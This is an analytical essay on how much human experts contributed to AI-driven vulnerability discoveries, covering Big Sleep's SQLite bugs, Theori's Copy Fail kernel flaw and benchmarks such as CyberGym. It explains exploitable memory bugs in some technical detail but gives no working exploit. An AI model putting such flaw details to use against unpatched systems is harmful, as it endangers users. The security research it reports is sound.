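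So repeated runs are worthwhile only if checking their results takes little time. Heelan compares language models to fuzzing for this reason, and describes both as ways of "sampling from a distribution". The SQLite developers' fuzzer tries roughly 500 million inputs each day, and nearly all of them trigger no bug, but nobody has to look at them. If one person had to check each input for ten minutes, one day's inputs would take about 9,500 years.

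Semgrep similarly argues that a cheaper model can still make financial sense if it needs ten runs to find a bug but costs a tenth as much per run. This is true of the model's price, but ten runs also produce about ten times as many false reports as one, unless the cheaper model reports fewer bugs per run. An hour of a person's time checking reports costs the same whichever model produced them.

Having the model prove each claim by making the program fail can reduce the work of checking. Semgrep recommends this as a way to identify real bugs, but warns that it also discards real bugs the model can't trigger. It might have discarded the logoff bug, because a test that missed the right moment would have made a correct report look false. The method suits the Kerberos bug much better, because that bug needs no special timing.

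Another possibility is to compare the runs and look first at findings that several of them report. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten runs of the same scan on Pillow, a Python image library. In each run, a language model judged the same 8,115 suspicious places in the code and reported between 125 and 147 flaws. Together the runs reported 243 different flaws, of which only 56 appeared in all ten. The second run added 32 new findings on average, the third added 18, and five runs together found about 86% of the total.

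Within a run, the model sometimes judged the same finding more than once. When it judged the code faulty several times, all ten runs reported the finding 73% of the time, compared with about 16% when it did so only once. Agreement within one run is therefore a fairly good sign that other runs will agree, but it doesn't prove that the finding is correct, because a model can make the same mistake in every run.

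Looking for bugs that several runs reported might have worked well for Heelan on the session-setup code. Eight of the 36 reports described the Kerberos bug, which would have stood out if the 28 false reports all described different things. He doesn't say whether they did. On the larger input, o3 reported the Kerberos bug in one run and may have reported the new logoff bug in only one as well. Requiring at least two runs to report a bug would have ruled out the Kerberos bug, and quite possibly the logoff bug too.

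## How did Big Sleep get from a chosen SQLite commit to a new bug?

Heelan sent o3 one question at a time and checked the answers himself, whereas Google's agent Big Sleep could look up SQLite's code, run the program, and try something else when a test failed. In the run that found the 2024 bug, people gave Big Sleep a commit to start from, and it formed a vague theory about what might be wrong nearby. While testing this theory, it made SQLite crash because of a different mistake, which SQLite's developers had made eleven weeks after that commit.

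### The tools that came from Naptime

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which Google Project Zero had been developing since mid-2023. Glazunov and Brand (2024) introduced Naptime in June 2024.

Naptime gives a language model four tools, based on those a human researcher would use:

- The code browser shows the source code of a function or variable and lists the places that refer to it.
- The Python tool runs short scripts, for example to do exact arithmetic or build a complicated input.
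- The debugger runs the program on an input, and can pause at a chosen line to show what the variables contain.
- The reporter ends the run, either with a claim of success or because the model can't get any further.

When the model claims success, the harness's controller checks the claim, usually by testing whether the program crashes. Claims of crashes that don't happen therefore never reach a person. The team also compiled the program with AddressSanitizer, which reports many invalid uses of memory, as KASAN does for kernel code.

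Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would explore several theories in one run, but found this very inefficient. They recommend several independent runs instead, so that the model can follow a separate theory in each and the controller can pick out the successful runs.

They published a run in which GPT-4 needed its tools to crash a small practice program. The model read the functions one after another and noticed that one of them copied text into a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory, without checking the length. It built an input that should have overflowed the buffer, but the program expected another number at the start and stopped early with an error message. The model worked out the problem from the message, added the number, and crashed the program, which it would have failed to do with only one attempt.

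The practice program came from CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that Meta published in 2024. Meta had given each model a whole program and asked for an input that would break it, without letting the model write down any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand compared this method with Naptime. The table shows their scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that later found the SQLite bug, where 1 would mean that it solved every test:

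| Tests | Direct answer, 1 run | Direct answer, 20 runs | Naptime, 1 run | Naptime, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

On the memory corruption tests, a single run with Naptime did slightly worse than a direct answer, and the tools helped only over many runs. It would therefore be useful to know how many runs Big Sleep took to find the SQLite bug, but Google hasn't published that number.

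The scores in the second row come from a corrected version of the tests. Some of the original programs contained an assertion, a line that stops the program if a stated condition is false, and a model could trigger it with an invalid character without finding the intended flaw. When Glazunov and Brand removed the assertion, GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 runs fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Someone therefore still has to check whether the cause of a crash matters for security.

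Glazunov and Brand thought Naptime needed substantial progress before it could make a difference to their daily work. Each program it was tested on was small and certain to contain a bug, whereas a large part of real security research is "finding the right places to look". For SQLite, the team did some of that work for the agent.

### Why the team chose variant analysis and SQLite

Attackers kept exploiting variants of bugs that developers had already fixed. Google Project Zero took this as a sign that fuzzing was missing these variants and that attackers found it worthwhile to look for them by hand. The team also thought language models were well suited to finding variants, because a past fix gives the model a concrete theory to start from.

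The choice of SQLite goes back to the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the August 2024 semifinal, automatic systems had to find and repair flaws in five open-source projects. Openwall (2024) lists them as Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite and Apache Tika. The organisers had planted artificial flaws in the code, but one competing system, Atlantis, also found a real one in SQLite.

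Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* explains that the bug was in an extension for searching text. The extension accepts options, each with a name and a value. If a user left out the value, SQLite looked for it one place past the end of the list, found an empty address there, and crashed. Team Atlanta concedes that human researchers might consider the bug trivial. It didn't count towards the team's score because the organisers hadn't planted it.

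SQLite's maintainer then did his own variant analysis. He fixed the bug by adding a check to the function that contained it, and he added the same check to two other functions with similar code. Those two turned out to have a suitable check already, so he later removed the new ones.

Atlantis had less human help with its target than Big Sleep did. Its developers didn't know that SQLite would be in the contest, although they had written their own auditing habits into its prompts. The Big Sleep team knew about Atlantis's find and picked SQLite to see whether its own agent could discover a more serious bug.

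### What people supplied

The Big Sleep team collected recent commits to SQLite and manually removed those that were trivial or only changed documentation. For each remaining commit, the team gave the agent the developers' description of the change and the diff, which lists the lines removed and added. The team then prompted the agent to review the current version of SQLite for related problems that might remain.

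Big Sleep did a looser form of variant analysis than Google's description suggests, because the commit it started from didn't necessarily fix a vulnerability. People apparently only discarded commits that looked useless, rather than picking out promising ones. The agent could read the rest of the source code and, unlike o3, was not told to look for a particular type of bug.

The team also supplied a working copy of SQLite's command-line shell, a program in which users type queries directly. This mattered because the shell includes some extensions that the SQLite library leaves out, including the one with the bug.

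The copy was also a debug build with SQLite's assertions switched on. If a calendar program contains an assertion that the month must be between 1 and 12, a debug build stops if the month is 13. The release build, the version for ordinary users, normally leaves out such checks and carries on. According to a post in the SQLite forum thread *Bug*, the code's more than 6,000 assertions often catch problems that AddressSanitizer misses. When the inventor of AFL, a widely used fuzzer, switched them on, he began finding SQLite bugs much faster. Big Sleep had the same advantage from these checks, which SQLite's own developers had written.

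### The bug that Big Sleep found

A virtual table looks like an ordinary table in a query, but code produces its contents. SQLite's generate_series, for example, is a virtual table that can supply the whole numbers from 1 to 10 as ten rows without storing them.

When SQLite plans a query, it passes the query's conditions, such as "value is greater than 5", to the code for the virtual table, which decides which of them it can use. Each condition comes with the number of the column it applies to. If a condition applies to the rowid, a number that identifies a row, SQLite uses the special column number −1.

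In generate_series, the function seriesBestIndex handles these conditions. For the start, stop and step of the series, it records them in the first three positions of an array, a numbered row of storage places. It finds the position by subtracting 1 from the column number:

| Condition on | Column number | Position in the array |
|---|---|---|
| rowid | −1 | −2 |
| value | 0 | Handled separately |
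| start | 1 | 0 |
| stop | 2 | 1 |
| step | 3 | 2 |

An array has no position −2, so in a debug build an assertion fails and stops the program. A release build instead writes to the memory just before the array, an error called a buffer underflow. In the team's test, that memory held part of an address that the function was about to use, and the team concluded that an attacker could probably exploit the bug.

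The function used to skip every condition with a column number below that of start, including those on the rowid. On 22 August 2024, SQLite's *Check-in [d50b784807]* (2024) replaced this check so that generate_series could use conditions on the value column. The new code handled column 0 (value) but not column −1 (the rowid). The assertion was already in place, and is probably the one that SQLite's *Check-in [cd13b499a2]* (2018) added "to verify assumptions about the design".

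The fix, SQLite's *Check-in [41d58a01]* (2024), restores the old check and names the August change as the cause. It doesn't mention Google, but the function, the code and the 9 October date all match Google's account. The bug was therefore 48 days old when the developers fixed it and had not yet appeared in an official release.

The danger to users would have been limited even if the bug had reached a release. SQLite describes generate_series as an extension that comes with the command-line shell. Most programs that use SQLite contain only the library, so they would not have had the faulty code unless someone had added it. An attacker would also have needed a way to send their own query to the shell. Google's term "exploitable" refers to what the memory error could allow, and Google did not publish a working attack.

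### The successful run

The seed commit in the successful run dates from 4 June 2024. SQLite (2024) describes it as an improvement to query planning for virtual tables when several alternatives in a query share a condition. It changed several files, and Google Project Zero calls it "fairly large and non-obvious".

The agent began with a reasonable summary of the change. It guessed that the most likely vulnerability was a mistake in handling conditions in one of two planning functions that the commit had changed. Neither function contained the bug, but one of them, whereLoopAddVirtualOne, passes conditions to the virtual table's own code.

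After reading more of the code, the agent formed a more concrete theory and tried to test it by adapting the seed commit's test case and running it in the debugger. The test failed because it needed a virtual table from a module called TCL, which Google's build did not include.

After the error message, the agent looked for a virtual table that it could use instead. It searched the code, found several in the shell, and picked generate_series "for now as a starting point". It then set out to write a query that "might trigger incorrect constraint handling" (a constraint is a condition in a query). Google acknowledges in its commentary that this aim was still quite vague. The query reached whereLoopAddVirtualOne as intended, SQLite called seriesBestIndex from there, and the assertion stopped the program.

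The agent's explanations became much better after the crash. It worked out that the column number had to be outside the expected range, that a condition on the rowid has the column number −1, and that the subtraction turns this into −2. It wrote a short query with a rowid condition, confirmed that SQLite crashed again, and produced a summary that the team considered almost ready to send to the developers.

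The crash had supplied much of this explanation. When an assertion fails, the debugger shows the file, the line, the function and the condition that was false. The agent still had to find out how an impossible number could get there, but it no longer had to search for where something was wrong.

Even then, the agent made small mistakes. It mixed up the column numbers of stop and step, and it suggested that any column number below 1 would cause the crash, although the code handles column 0 separately. These mistakes didn't matter, because it chose the rowid for its test. More importantly, the agent's published report describes only a failed assertion. The team discusses in its own commentary whether a release build would overwrite memory and how serious that would be, so people, rather than the agent, seem to have identified the crash as a security vulnerability.

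The missing TCL module may have been lucky, because if the adapted test had worked, the agent could have carried on with the TCL table and never used generate_series. In other cases, however, the model used generate_series straight away, without searching for a suitable table. The team attributed this to the model's existing knowledge of SQLite and said it seemed to know a lot more about the program than they did.

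### How much the seed commit helped

Big Sleep's discovery is an unusual result for variant analysis because the faulty code dates from August, after the developers made the seed commit in June. The agent could find the mistake because the team had asked for a review of the current code.

Google Project Zero acknowledges that the bug is only loosely related to the seed commit. It adds that this often happens with human researchers too, because someone who has understood one bug tends to notice other problems in the same program. The commit led the agent to send queries with conditions to virtual tables, which is where the bug was. This was a much better starting point than an arbitrary place in SQLite's roughly 155,800 lines, but the commit contained no hint about the rowid or generate_series.

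The August change would have been a far better clue. Its diff shows the deleted check and, a few lines below, the assertion that depended on it. If the team collected all substantial commits between June and early October, this one was presumably among them, but Google doesn't say whether the agent started from it. A run that started there and found nothing would be an important failure. If such a run found the same bug, the choice of seed commit mattered less than the single published run suggests.

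### Could a fuzzer have found the bug?

A very short query triggers the bug, but years of fuzzing had not found it. The bug was only seven weeks old, and the usual fuzzers weren't testing the new code. Google's OSS-Fuzz service used a version of SQLite without generate_series. Another harness, fuzzershell.c, included the table but had an older version of the function without the mistake. According to a comment in the Chromium browser project's copy of this file, the code for generate_series was copied and pasted from the main source, so later changes there would not have reached it automatically. SQLite also had a set-up for fuzzing the same shell that Big Sleep used, but hardly anyone seems to have run it.

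The Big Sleep team then tried to find the bug by fuzzing. It ran the fuzzer AFL on the shell, starting from example queries that contained the words "generate_series" and "rowid". After 150 CPU-hours, AFL had not found the bug. Adding the words to AFL's dictionary, the list of terms it can insert into a query, didn't solve the problem either. According to the team, AFL could find the bug quickly only if one of its examples was already very close to a query that triggers it.

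AFL builds on inputs that reach new code. This works badly here because a condition on the rowid runs the same lines as a harmless condition on the start column, with only the column number changed. AFL's changes to its inputs also ignore the rules of SQL, so SQLite rejects most of them before they reach a virtual table.

The experiment shows that the bug wasn't trivial for AFL to find, but 150 CPU-hours is a small search by SQLite's standards. The developers' own fuzzer runs on about 16 cores and uses that much computing time in less than ten hours. Google doesn't say how much computing time Big Sleep needed, so it can't be compared with AFL's 150 CPU-hours.

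A grammar-based fuzzer would have been harder to beat. Such fuzzers build queries according to the rules of SQL, so SQLite accepts far more of them. Maik (2023), in *Assertion violation and Heap Buffer Overflow*, reported what he believed were four separate problems in SQLite after testing tools of this kind. If a fuzzer queried generate_series with one condition at a time, choosing at random among the rowid and the table's four columns, one query in five would trip the assertion, and the fuzzer would need less than a second. But its developer would have had to think of including this table and the rowid, which would also be an expert's choice.

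The Big Sleep team didn't run such a comparison. In 2024, it called its results "highly experimental" and expected a fuzzer written specifically for the target to be "at least as effective" as its agent at finding vulnerabilities. But it hoped that agents would find some bugs that fuzzers miss and also explain them, which a fuzzer can't do.

### The numbers Google did not publish

Google Project Zero does not say how many commits it gave the agent, how many times it ran the agent on each, or how many runs failed. It published highlights from one run and left out several steps between them. It also mentions what the model did in other cases, so there must have been more runs, but it doesn't say whether any of those also found the bug.

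The success rate is therefore unknown. If the team tried 20 commits with 10 runs each and one run succeeded, the rate was 1 in 200. If they tried 500 commits with 20 runs each, it was 1 in 10,000. A reader who sees only the successful run cannot tell these cases apart, but the second would be much more like a very large random search. Such counts can be reported, since Heelan published his successes and failures, and Glazunov and Brand gave results for 1, 10 and 20 runs on their practice programs.

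Google also doesn't give the number of false reports. The controller would have rejected any claim without a crash, so the team probably had far less to read than Heelan did. But some crashes may have come from failed assertions that posed no danger to users, and somebody would have had to filter those out. Google doesn't mention any such crashes or say how much time its researchers spent checking.

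Anyone with the August version of the shell could repeat the crash, which confirms that the bug was real. According to Google's *A summer of security*, Big Sleep has since found more vulnerabilities, including the SQLite flaw of 2025, so the first find was probably not a fluke. However, Google's account of the 2024 find doesn't include how many runs it takes to find a bug or what they cost, which anyone planning a similar search would need to know.

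## What did people supply in the later SQLite and Linux kernel cases?

The searches that led to the second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, and to Copy Fail, the Linux kernel flaw of 2026, each began with something a person had noticed, although Google and Theori both credited an AI system with the discovery in their announcements. Google has published only a few sentences about its search, much less than it did about the 2024 SQLite bug. Theori released the full instructions it gave its tool.

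### The lead on the second SQLite flaw

In 2025, Google's threat analysts found signs that attackers were preparing to use a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. According to a Google spokesperson quoted in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, the analysts "could not immediately identify the vulnerability", so they passed their "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it. An indicator is a trace of an attacker's activity, such as a suspicious file, a network address or a fragment of code.

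SQLite numbers the columns that appear in an aggregate query (one that computes a value such as a total or an average), but it stored these numbers as signed 16-bit integers, which can't hold anything above 32,767. According to the Google advisory quoted in *SQLite* (Coopersmith, 2025), if a query had more columns than that, the number turned negative, and SQLite used it to read and write memory outside an array.

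As with the 2024 bug, the negative number triggers an assertion failure in a debug build. If Google's team gave the agent such a build again, that failure could have confirmed the flaw. A fuzzer that writes short queries would never get near 32,767 columns, which may be why years of testing missed the flaw.

SQLite's developers fixed the vulnerability quickly, although the published dates conflict. Google's advisory dates the report to 28 June 2025 and the fix to 30 June, but Coopersmith notes that version 3.50.2, which contains the fix, came out on 28 June. The 30 June date is probably wrong, or refers to something other than the code change.

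### Two credits on the same day

Google announced the find on 15 July 2025. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, wrote that "the Big Sleep agent discovered" the flaw, "based on intel from Google Threat Intelligence". Google believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil a real-world attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

The CVE record, published the same day, lists the finder as "Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, with assistance from Google Big Sleep" in the copy hosted by MITRE (2025). Google issued the record, so it described Big Sleep as the discoverer in its announcement but as an assistant in the formal credit.

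Neither version quite fits the spokesperson's account that the analysts supplied the lead and other people ran Big Sleep. Stolyarov belongs to the group that tracks attackers, so he may have been credited for the lead. Or he may have joined the search and identified the flaw from Big Sleep's output, in which case the agent did less than Walker's wording suggests. Neither text names the colleagues who ran the agent.

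Walker also wrote that Google had used threat intelligence and Big Sleep together to "predict" that someone was about to use the vulnerability. According to the spokesperson, the analysts made that prediction before Big Sleep had found anything, and Big Sleep then worked out which flaw the attackers had.

The announcement also described the flaw as more serious than the record supports. Walker called it critical, but Google scored it 7.2 out of 10, which is "high"; "critical" starts at 9. SQLite's developers described it in milder terms still, as a read past the end of an array by an attacker who can already insert SQL statements. Google's advisory, however, describes writes as well as reads and warns that an attacker might be able to run code.

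### What the indicators could have given away

Google declined to tell The Record what the indicators were or who the attackers were. It may have had good reason, since details could show attackers how the company watches them. But how much of the work the agent did depends almost entirely on what was in those indicators.

The term "limited indicators" could cover very different amounts of information. If the analysts knew only that the attackers were interested in SQLite, Big Sleep would have had to search all of SQLite for a flaw of an unknown type, and finding the right one would be very impressive. But if they had recovered part of the attackers' code, containing a database query with 40,000 columns, an engineer who knew SQLite might have guessed from the number alone that some counter was overflowing, and Big Sleep would only have had to find the counter.

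The best hint about what people supplied comes from Sandra Joyce, head of Google Threat Intelligence. She writes in *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news* (Joyce, 2025) that a person would have had to go through "two different versions" of the source code to find the vulnerability. This suggests that the agent compared two versions of SQLite, which would have narrowed the search to the places where they differ. It would also resemble the 2024 set-up, in which the team gave the agent the changes made by individual commits.

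Joyce doesn't say which versions she means or who chose them, and the CVE record doesn't help. It lists every version before 3.50.2 as affected, but such a range often means only that nobody looked up the first faulty version. If the flaw had been there from the beginning, comparing two older versions would not have shown where it was introduced.

Joyce's remark is mainly about speed. She thinks a person could have done the same comparison, but that it would have taken too long when an attack was imminent. Google doesn't say how long Big Sleep's search took, so it can't be compared with a person's. Google also doesn't give the number of runs or false reports.

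SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused a request for more technical details. Google's late-August advisory explains the faulty code, and anyone can check that explanation. But outsiders can't tell whether the agent found the flaw from a faint clue or completed the last step of an investigation that people had nearly finished.

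### Evidence of the planned attack

Outsiders also cannot verify Google's claim that an attack was coming. SecurityWeek could not find out how Google had determined this. It noted that there appeared to be no public reports of attackers exploiting SQLite flaws, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had none in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. However, the catalogue is incomplete, and an attack that Google had prevented would not be in it.

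CISA has since added its own assessment to the CVE record. As of April 2026, MITRE's copy listed exploitation as "poc", meaning that a demonstration of the flaw exists. CISA uses "active" when it has evidence of attacks.

One unconfirmed report, however, suggests that CVE-2025-6965 may have been exploited. A post listed by CIRCL cites GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, about a SQLite flaw that a June Android security bulletin marked as exploited. The post's author looked up the patch for that flaw and found that it was the patch for CVE-2025-6965, but wasn't sure whether the bulletin's identifier and CVE-2025-6965 describe the same flaw or two variants of it.

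If the post is right, attackers wanted this flaw, which would support the analysts' warning. It would also raise doubts about Google's claim to have "cut it off beforehand". The post and Google's claim could still both be true, because a fix in SQLite protects a phone only after the manufacturer delivers it, and attackers may have used the flaw in the meantime.

### Human review of Big Sleep's other reports

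In August 2025, Google announced 20 more vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found in programs such as the video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. Google's spokesperson Kimberly Samra told TechCrunch, in a statement quoted by Slashdot, that the company had "a human expert in the loop before reporting", but that the agent had found and reproduced each vulnerability "without human intervention".

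People therefore did at least the last part of the triage. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* presents this review as a safeguard against false positives. The 20 flaws are the reports that passed it. Calculating the agent's precision would also require knowing how many reports the experts rejected.

Samra's statement covers who found and reproduced the flaws, but not who chose the code to search. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president for security engineering, said the flaws came from a large-scale run, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*. In a run that large, people may have named only the programs and left the rest to software, in which case the discoveries were not expert-directed. Or they may have prepared lists of commits, as they did in 2024.

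Google made no such claim for CVE-2025-6965. Its announcement mentions the threat intelligence in the same sentence as the discovery, so a careful reader would have known from the start that the agent had help.

### Lee's suspicion about the kernel's cryptographic code

Copy Fail began with Taeyang Lee's work for kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for breaking into the Linux kernel. Lee had mapped the ways an attacker can reach AF_ALG, an interface that lets ordinary programs have the kernel encrypt or decrypt data.

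He noticed that if a program sends a file to AF_ALG with splice(), which moves data without copying it, the cryptographic code gets references to the page cache instead of its own copy. The page cache is the memory where the kernel keeps the contents of files that programs have read, so that it doesn't have to fetch them from the disk again. Every program that opens a file sees the same cached contents.

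According to Im, Lee suspected this was an "underexplored source of vulnerabilities". The cryptographic code keeps its data in scatterlists, which are lists of separate pieces of memory that the code treats as one continuous stretch. Code that works through such a list might not distinguish between pieces that belong to the user's program and pieces that belong to a file the user isn't allowed to change.

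Meanwhile, other researchers at Theori were using Xint Code on Android drivers and on XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems. They had found critical vulnerabilities there and wanted to try Linux next. They started with the kernel's crypto directory because the company already knew it well, presumably in large part through Lee. His earlier work supplied the clue and probably also influenced the choice of code.

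### Three changes that caused the flaw

Copy Fail resulted from changes that kernel developers made at three times. In 2011, they added authencesn, a routine for encrypted network traffic, which stored intermediate results in its caller's output area. This did no harm at the time because only one part of the kernel called the routine.

In 2015, AF_ALG gained support for this kind of encryption, including for data that arrives through splice(). The developers also adapted authencesn to a new internal interface, which led it to write four bytes past the end of its proper output. Files were still safe because the kernel kept the input, which included references to the page cache, in a separate list from the output.

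In 2017, an optimisation made AF_ALG use one combined list for input and output. This attached the last part of the input to the end of the output area, where authencesn wrote its four extra bytes. A user could therefore change the cached contents of a file they were only allowed to read, and use that to take over the machine.

Im writes that each change was reasonable on its own, but nobody had connected them. Lee knew how file data gets into the cryptographic code. Finding the flaw also required knowing what AF_ALG does with its lists and that one routine among many writes where it shouldn't.

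### What the operator prompt gave away

Xint Code has an optional "operator prompt", in which a person can give the tool background for a scan. The prompt for Copy Fail has three sentences. The first identifies the code as the crypto directory. In the second, the operator asks the tool to examine "all codepaths reachable from userspace syscalls", meaning all the code an ordinary program can trigger by calling the kernel.

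The third sentence is Lee's observation that splice() can deliver references to the page cache of read-only files, possibly including setuid binaries, into the input scatterlists of the cryptographic code. Setuid binaries are programs that run with their owner's rights (often the administrator's), whoever starts them.

| What one needs to know to find Copy Fail | In the prompt? |
|---|---|
| Which directory contains the faulty code | Yes |
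| Where the attacker starts | Yes: from an ordinary program |
| How file data gets into the cryptographic code | Yes |
| Why a change to that data would be dangerous | Partly: the prompt mentions read-only files and setuid binaries |
| What type of bug to look for | No |
| That AF_ALG attaches part of the input to the output | No |
| That authencesn writes past the end of its output | No |

The prompt doesn't name AF_ALG or authencesn, or refer to the 2017 change. The tool had to find the two facts in the last rows and determine that together they let a user change a file. That was a substantial part of the work, and human reviewers had not done it in almost nine years.

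Lee's observation was already true in 2015, two years before the flaw existed. It is also true of the repaired kernel, in which file data can still enter the input list but no longer becomes part of the output. The observation therefore can't have revealed the flaw itself. Running the same prompt on the repaired code could show how often the tool reports a flaw of this kind that isn't there, but Im mentions no such test.

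Still, the observation was a very good clue. If someone points out that read-only files reach a certain piece of code, the obvious question is whether anything there writes to them. The tool could then concentrate on code that writes to scatterlists and largely ignore other kinds of mistakes. Otherwise it would have had to find that the path through splice() was important, which Lee knew from experience.

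Lee's observation was closer to the flaw than Big Sleep's seed commit had been in 2024, because it is itself part of Copy Fail. Lee supplied a crucial fact and left the type of bug open, the opposite of what Heelan had done with o3.

The operator prompt is optional, so Theori could have scanned the directory without Lee's observation. Im doesn't say whether it did. If a scan without the clue also reported Copy Fail, Lee's main contribution would have been the choice of directory. (Others have since tried other models on the same code, with different amounts of help.)

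### What the one-hour scan leaves out

The scan took about an hour, and Copy Fail was its most severe finding. That hour doesn't include Lee's earlier research for kernelCTF, which the third sentence of the prompt depended on, or the time people spent checking the result afterwards. It also doesn't measure how much computation the tool used, because a program that sends a thousand queries to a model at the same time can get through a thousand hours of model work in one hour.

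Theori (2026) nevertheless centres its press release on the hour, contrasting it with the nine years in which security experts and open-source developers missed the flaw. But those experts didn't spend nine years looking for this flaw, and most had probably never looked at this part of the kernel. It would be fairer to compare the hour with the time another expert needs to find the flaw after hearing Lee's observation, but nobody has measured that.

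Theori has not published how many findings the scan produced or how many were false. Im mentions other high-severity vulnerabilities, including a second one that lets a user gain extra privileges. These were still in private disclosure when the article appeared, so readers could not check them.

The number of attempts it took to get this result is also unclear. Im describes a single scan but doesn't say whether Theori had scanned the directory before with other prompts. The tool may have queried a model many times about each piece of code during that scan, so one Xint Code scan is not comparable to one of Heelan's runs.

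The missing numbers matter somewhat less here than they did for o3, because Xint Code sorts its findings by severity. Heelan had to look for the logoff bug among unranked reports, but anyone reading the crypto directory results from the top would have seen Copy Fail first, however long the list was. This only helps if the ranking is reliable. A tool that often puts false findings at the top would waste just as much of an expert's time, and one successful scan isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

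The evidence that Copy Fail is real is much stronger than the evidence for o3's logoff bug. It doesn't depend on timing, and Theori demonstrated it on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE. The kernel developers proposed a patch two days after the report and removed the 2017 optimisation altogether.

### "AI-assisted" or "found by Xint Code"

In his article, Im calls the find "AI-assisted" and credits Lee with the insight behind it. He describes the normal use of Xint Code (XC) similarly: "a researcher identifies the attack surface, XC analyzes it". An attack surface is all the places where an attacker can send data to a program. His account agrees well with the published prompt.

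The website that Theori set up to accompany Im's article has a banner reading "found by Xint Code" and, further down, an advertisement for the tool with a contact link. Theori offers to audit customers' programs in the same way, with "one operator prompt, no harnessing". That description is accurate but omits that the prompt for Copy Fail contained the result of an expert's earlier research. A customer without an expert like Lee would have to use a weaker prompt.

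On the same website, Theori claims "zero human intervention" for a hacking contest in which Xint Code found flaws in three database programs. Theori makes no such claim for Copy Fail, although it evidently advertises full autonomy when it thinks it can.

Theori's press release attributes the find to Xint Code in its opening lines. It later mentions the "expertise of Theori's research team" but doesn't name Lee. A journalist working from the release alone couldn't have known that one person's observation had started the search.

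Theori sells Xint Code and gains when readers give the tool most of the credit, so there is reason to be cautious about the banner and the press release. The same incentive makes Im's account of Lee's part more believable, because Theori has little reason to exaggerate how much help its product needed.

Sam James, a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo, wanted to know how much Theori had told the kernel's security team about the danger. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (James, 2026), he reasoned that the company must have understood the flaw when it reported it, because its promotion implied that the tool had analysed the flaw correctly and done "most of the work". He added that he didn't know whether this was true.

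Less than two hours later, James passed on a statement by Brian Pak, Theori's chief executive, that the company had sent the security team a working demonstration along with its report. This answered James's question about the disclosure, but it's unclear from Pak's statement whether a person or the tool wrote the demonstration.

In *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration*, the Chinese security company Antiy presents the find as an example of collaboration and describes the method as "researchers + AI platform". Antiy considers it a better example to study than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose methods it thinks are less well known. Theori did publish more about its find than Google did about CVE-2025-6965. Because the operator prompt is public, other researchers can give the same three sentences to another model, or leave out the third, and see whether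 it still finds the flaw.

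## How much do the supplied code and hints change the result?

Researchers can measure how much an expert contributes to a discovery by giving a model the same task with and without the expert's help. Heelan came close to this when he gave o3 more code and its successes fell from 8 in 100 runs to 1 in 100. Other researchers have since varied the help deliberately, mostly on known vulnerabilities.

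An expert can help a model in three ways:

- Narrowing the code means choosing the directory, file or function that the model reads.
- Naming the bug type means telling the model what sort of mistake to look for.
- Explaining the system means supplying facts about how the program works or what an attacker can do.

If a calendar program shows private appointments to strangers, an expert could help a model find the flaw by pointing to the file that handles sharing, suggesting that it look for a missing permission check, or explaining that the program treats anyone with a link as a guest. Heelan gave o3 all three kinds of help. The prompt for Copy Fail narrowed the code and described part of the system, but did not specify the type of bug.

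### From the bare code to the finished fix

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, from 1,507 old vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 programs. The agent has to write an input that crashes the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one. There are four levels of help:

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The code before the fix |
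| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw |
| 2 | Also a trace of the crash, with function names and line numbers |
| 3 | Also the fix and the repaired code |

GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, which adds a description of the flaw. The descriptions nearly tripled the success rate, though their median length is only 24 words. Adding the crash trace and the fix raised the rate much further.

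The descriptions usually combine all three kinds of help by giving the flaw's approximate location, type and cause. One names the faulty function and identifies the part of an image file that has to be too short. Comparing level 0 with level 1 therefore shows that a good hint matters, but not which part of the hint matters.

A description might also help a model recall a flaw from its training data. On the 142 flaws published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the description raised the number of successes only from 5 to 8 (3.5% to 5.6%). On the older flaws, it raised the success rate from about 3.5% to 9.7%. The smaller gain on newer flaws could be chance, since there were so few successes, and Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between old and new flaws at level 1.

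Level 0 also understates what an agent can discover, because it counts only the intended flaw. While trying to reproduce the described flaws, the agents triggered nine others that nobody had reported. The team then ran agents on the current versions of 431 programs without any description. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, and the researchers confirmed 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities from them, so agents could already find some vulnerabilities without a hint in 2025.

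The best score in the paper, 22.0% for GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks at level 1, is now mainly of historical interest. The developers of newer models, including Claude, Kimi and GLM, now use CyberGym in their own evaluations. But a higher score at level 1 doesn't show whether a model depends less on the description, which would require running it at level 0 as well.

### Naming the bug type

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested the bug type separately, using 40 flaws in 25 programs for which organisations had paid finders between $10 and $30,485. Eight agents each had up to three attempts at every flaw, with one of four amounts of information: only the program, the bug type, the bug type and the title of the original report, or the whole report. The bug types came from MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, such as "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", which means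 users can reach other people's data by changing an identifier.

The eight agents together succeeded in 13 of 320 cases without a hint and in 150 with the whole report. The two tasks differ slightly, since an agent without a hint could demonstrate any of the program's known flaws, while an agent with the report had to demonstrate the flaw that the report described.

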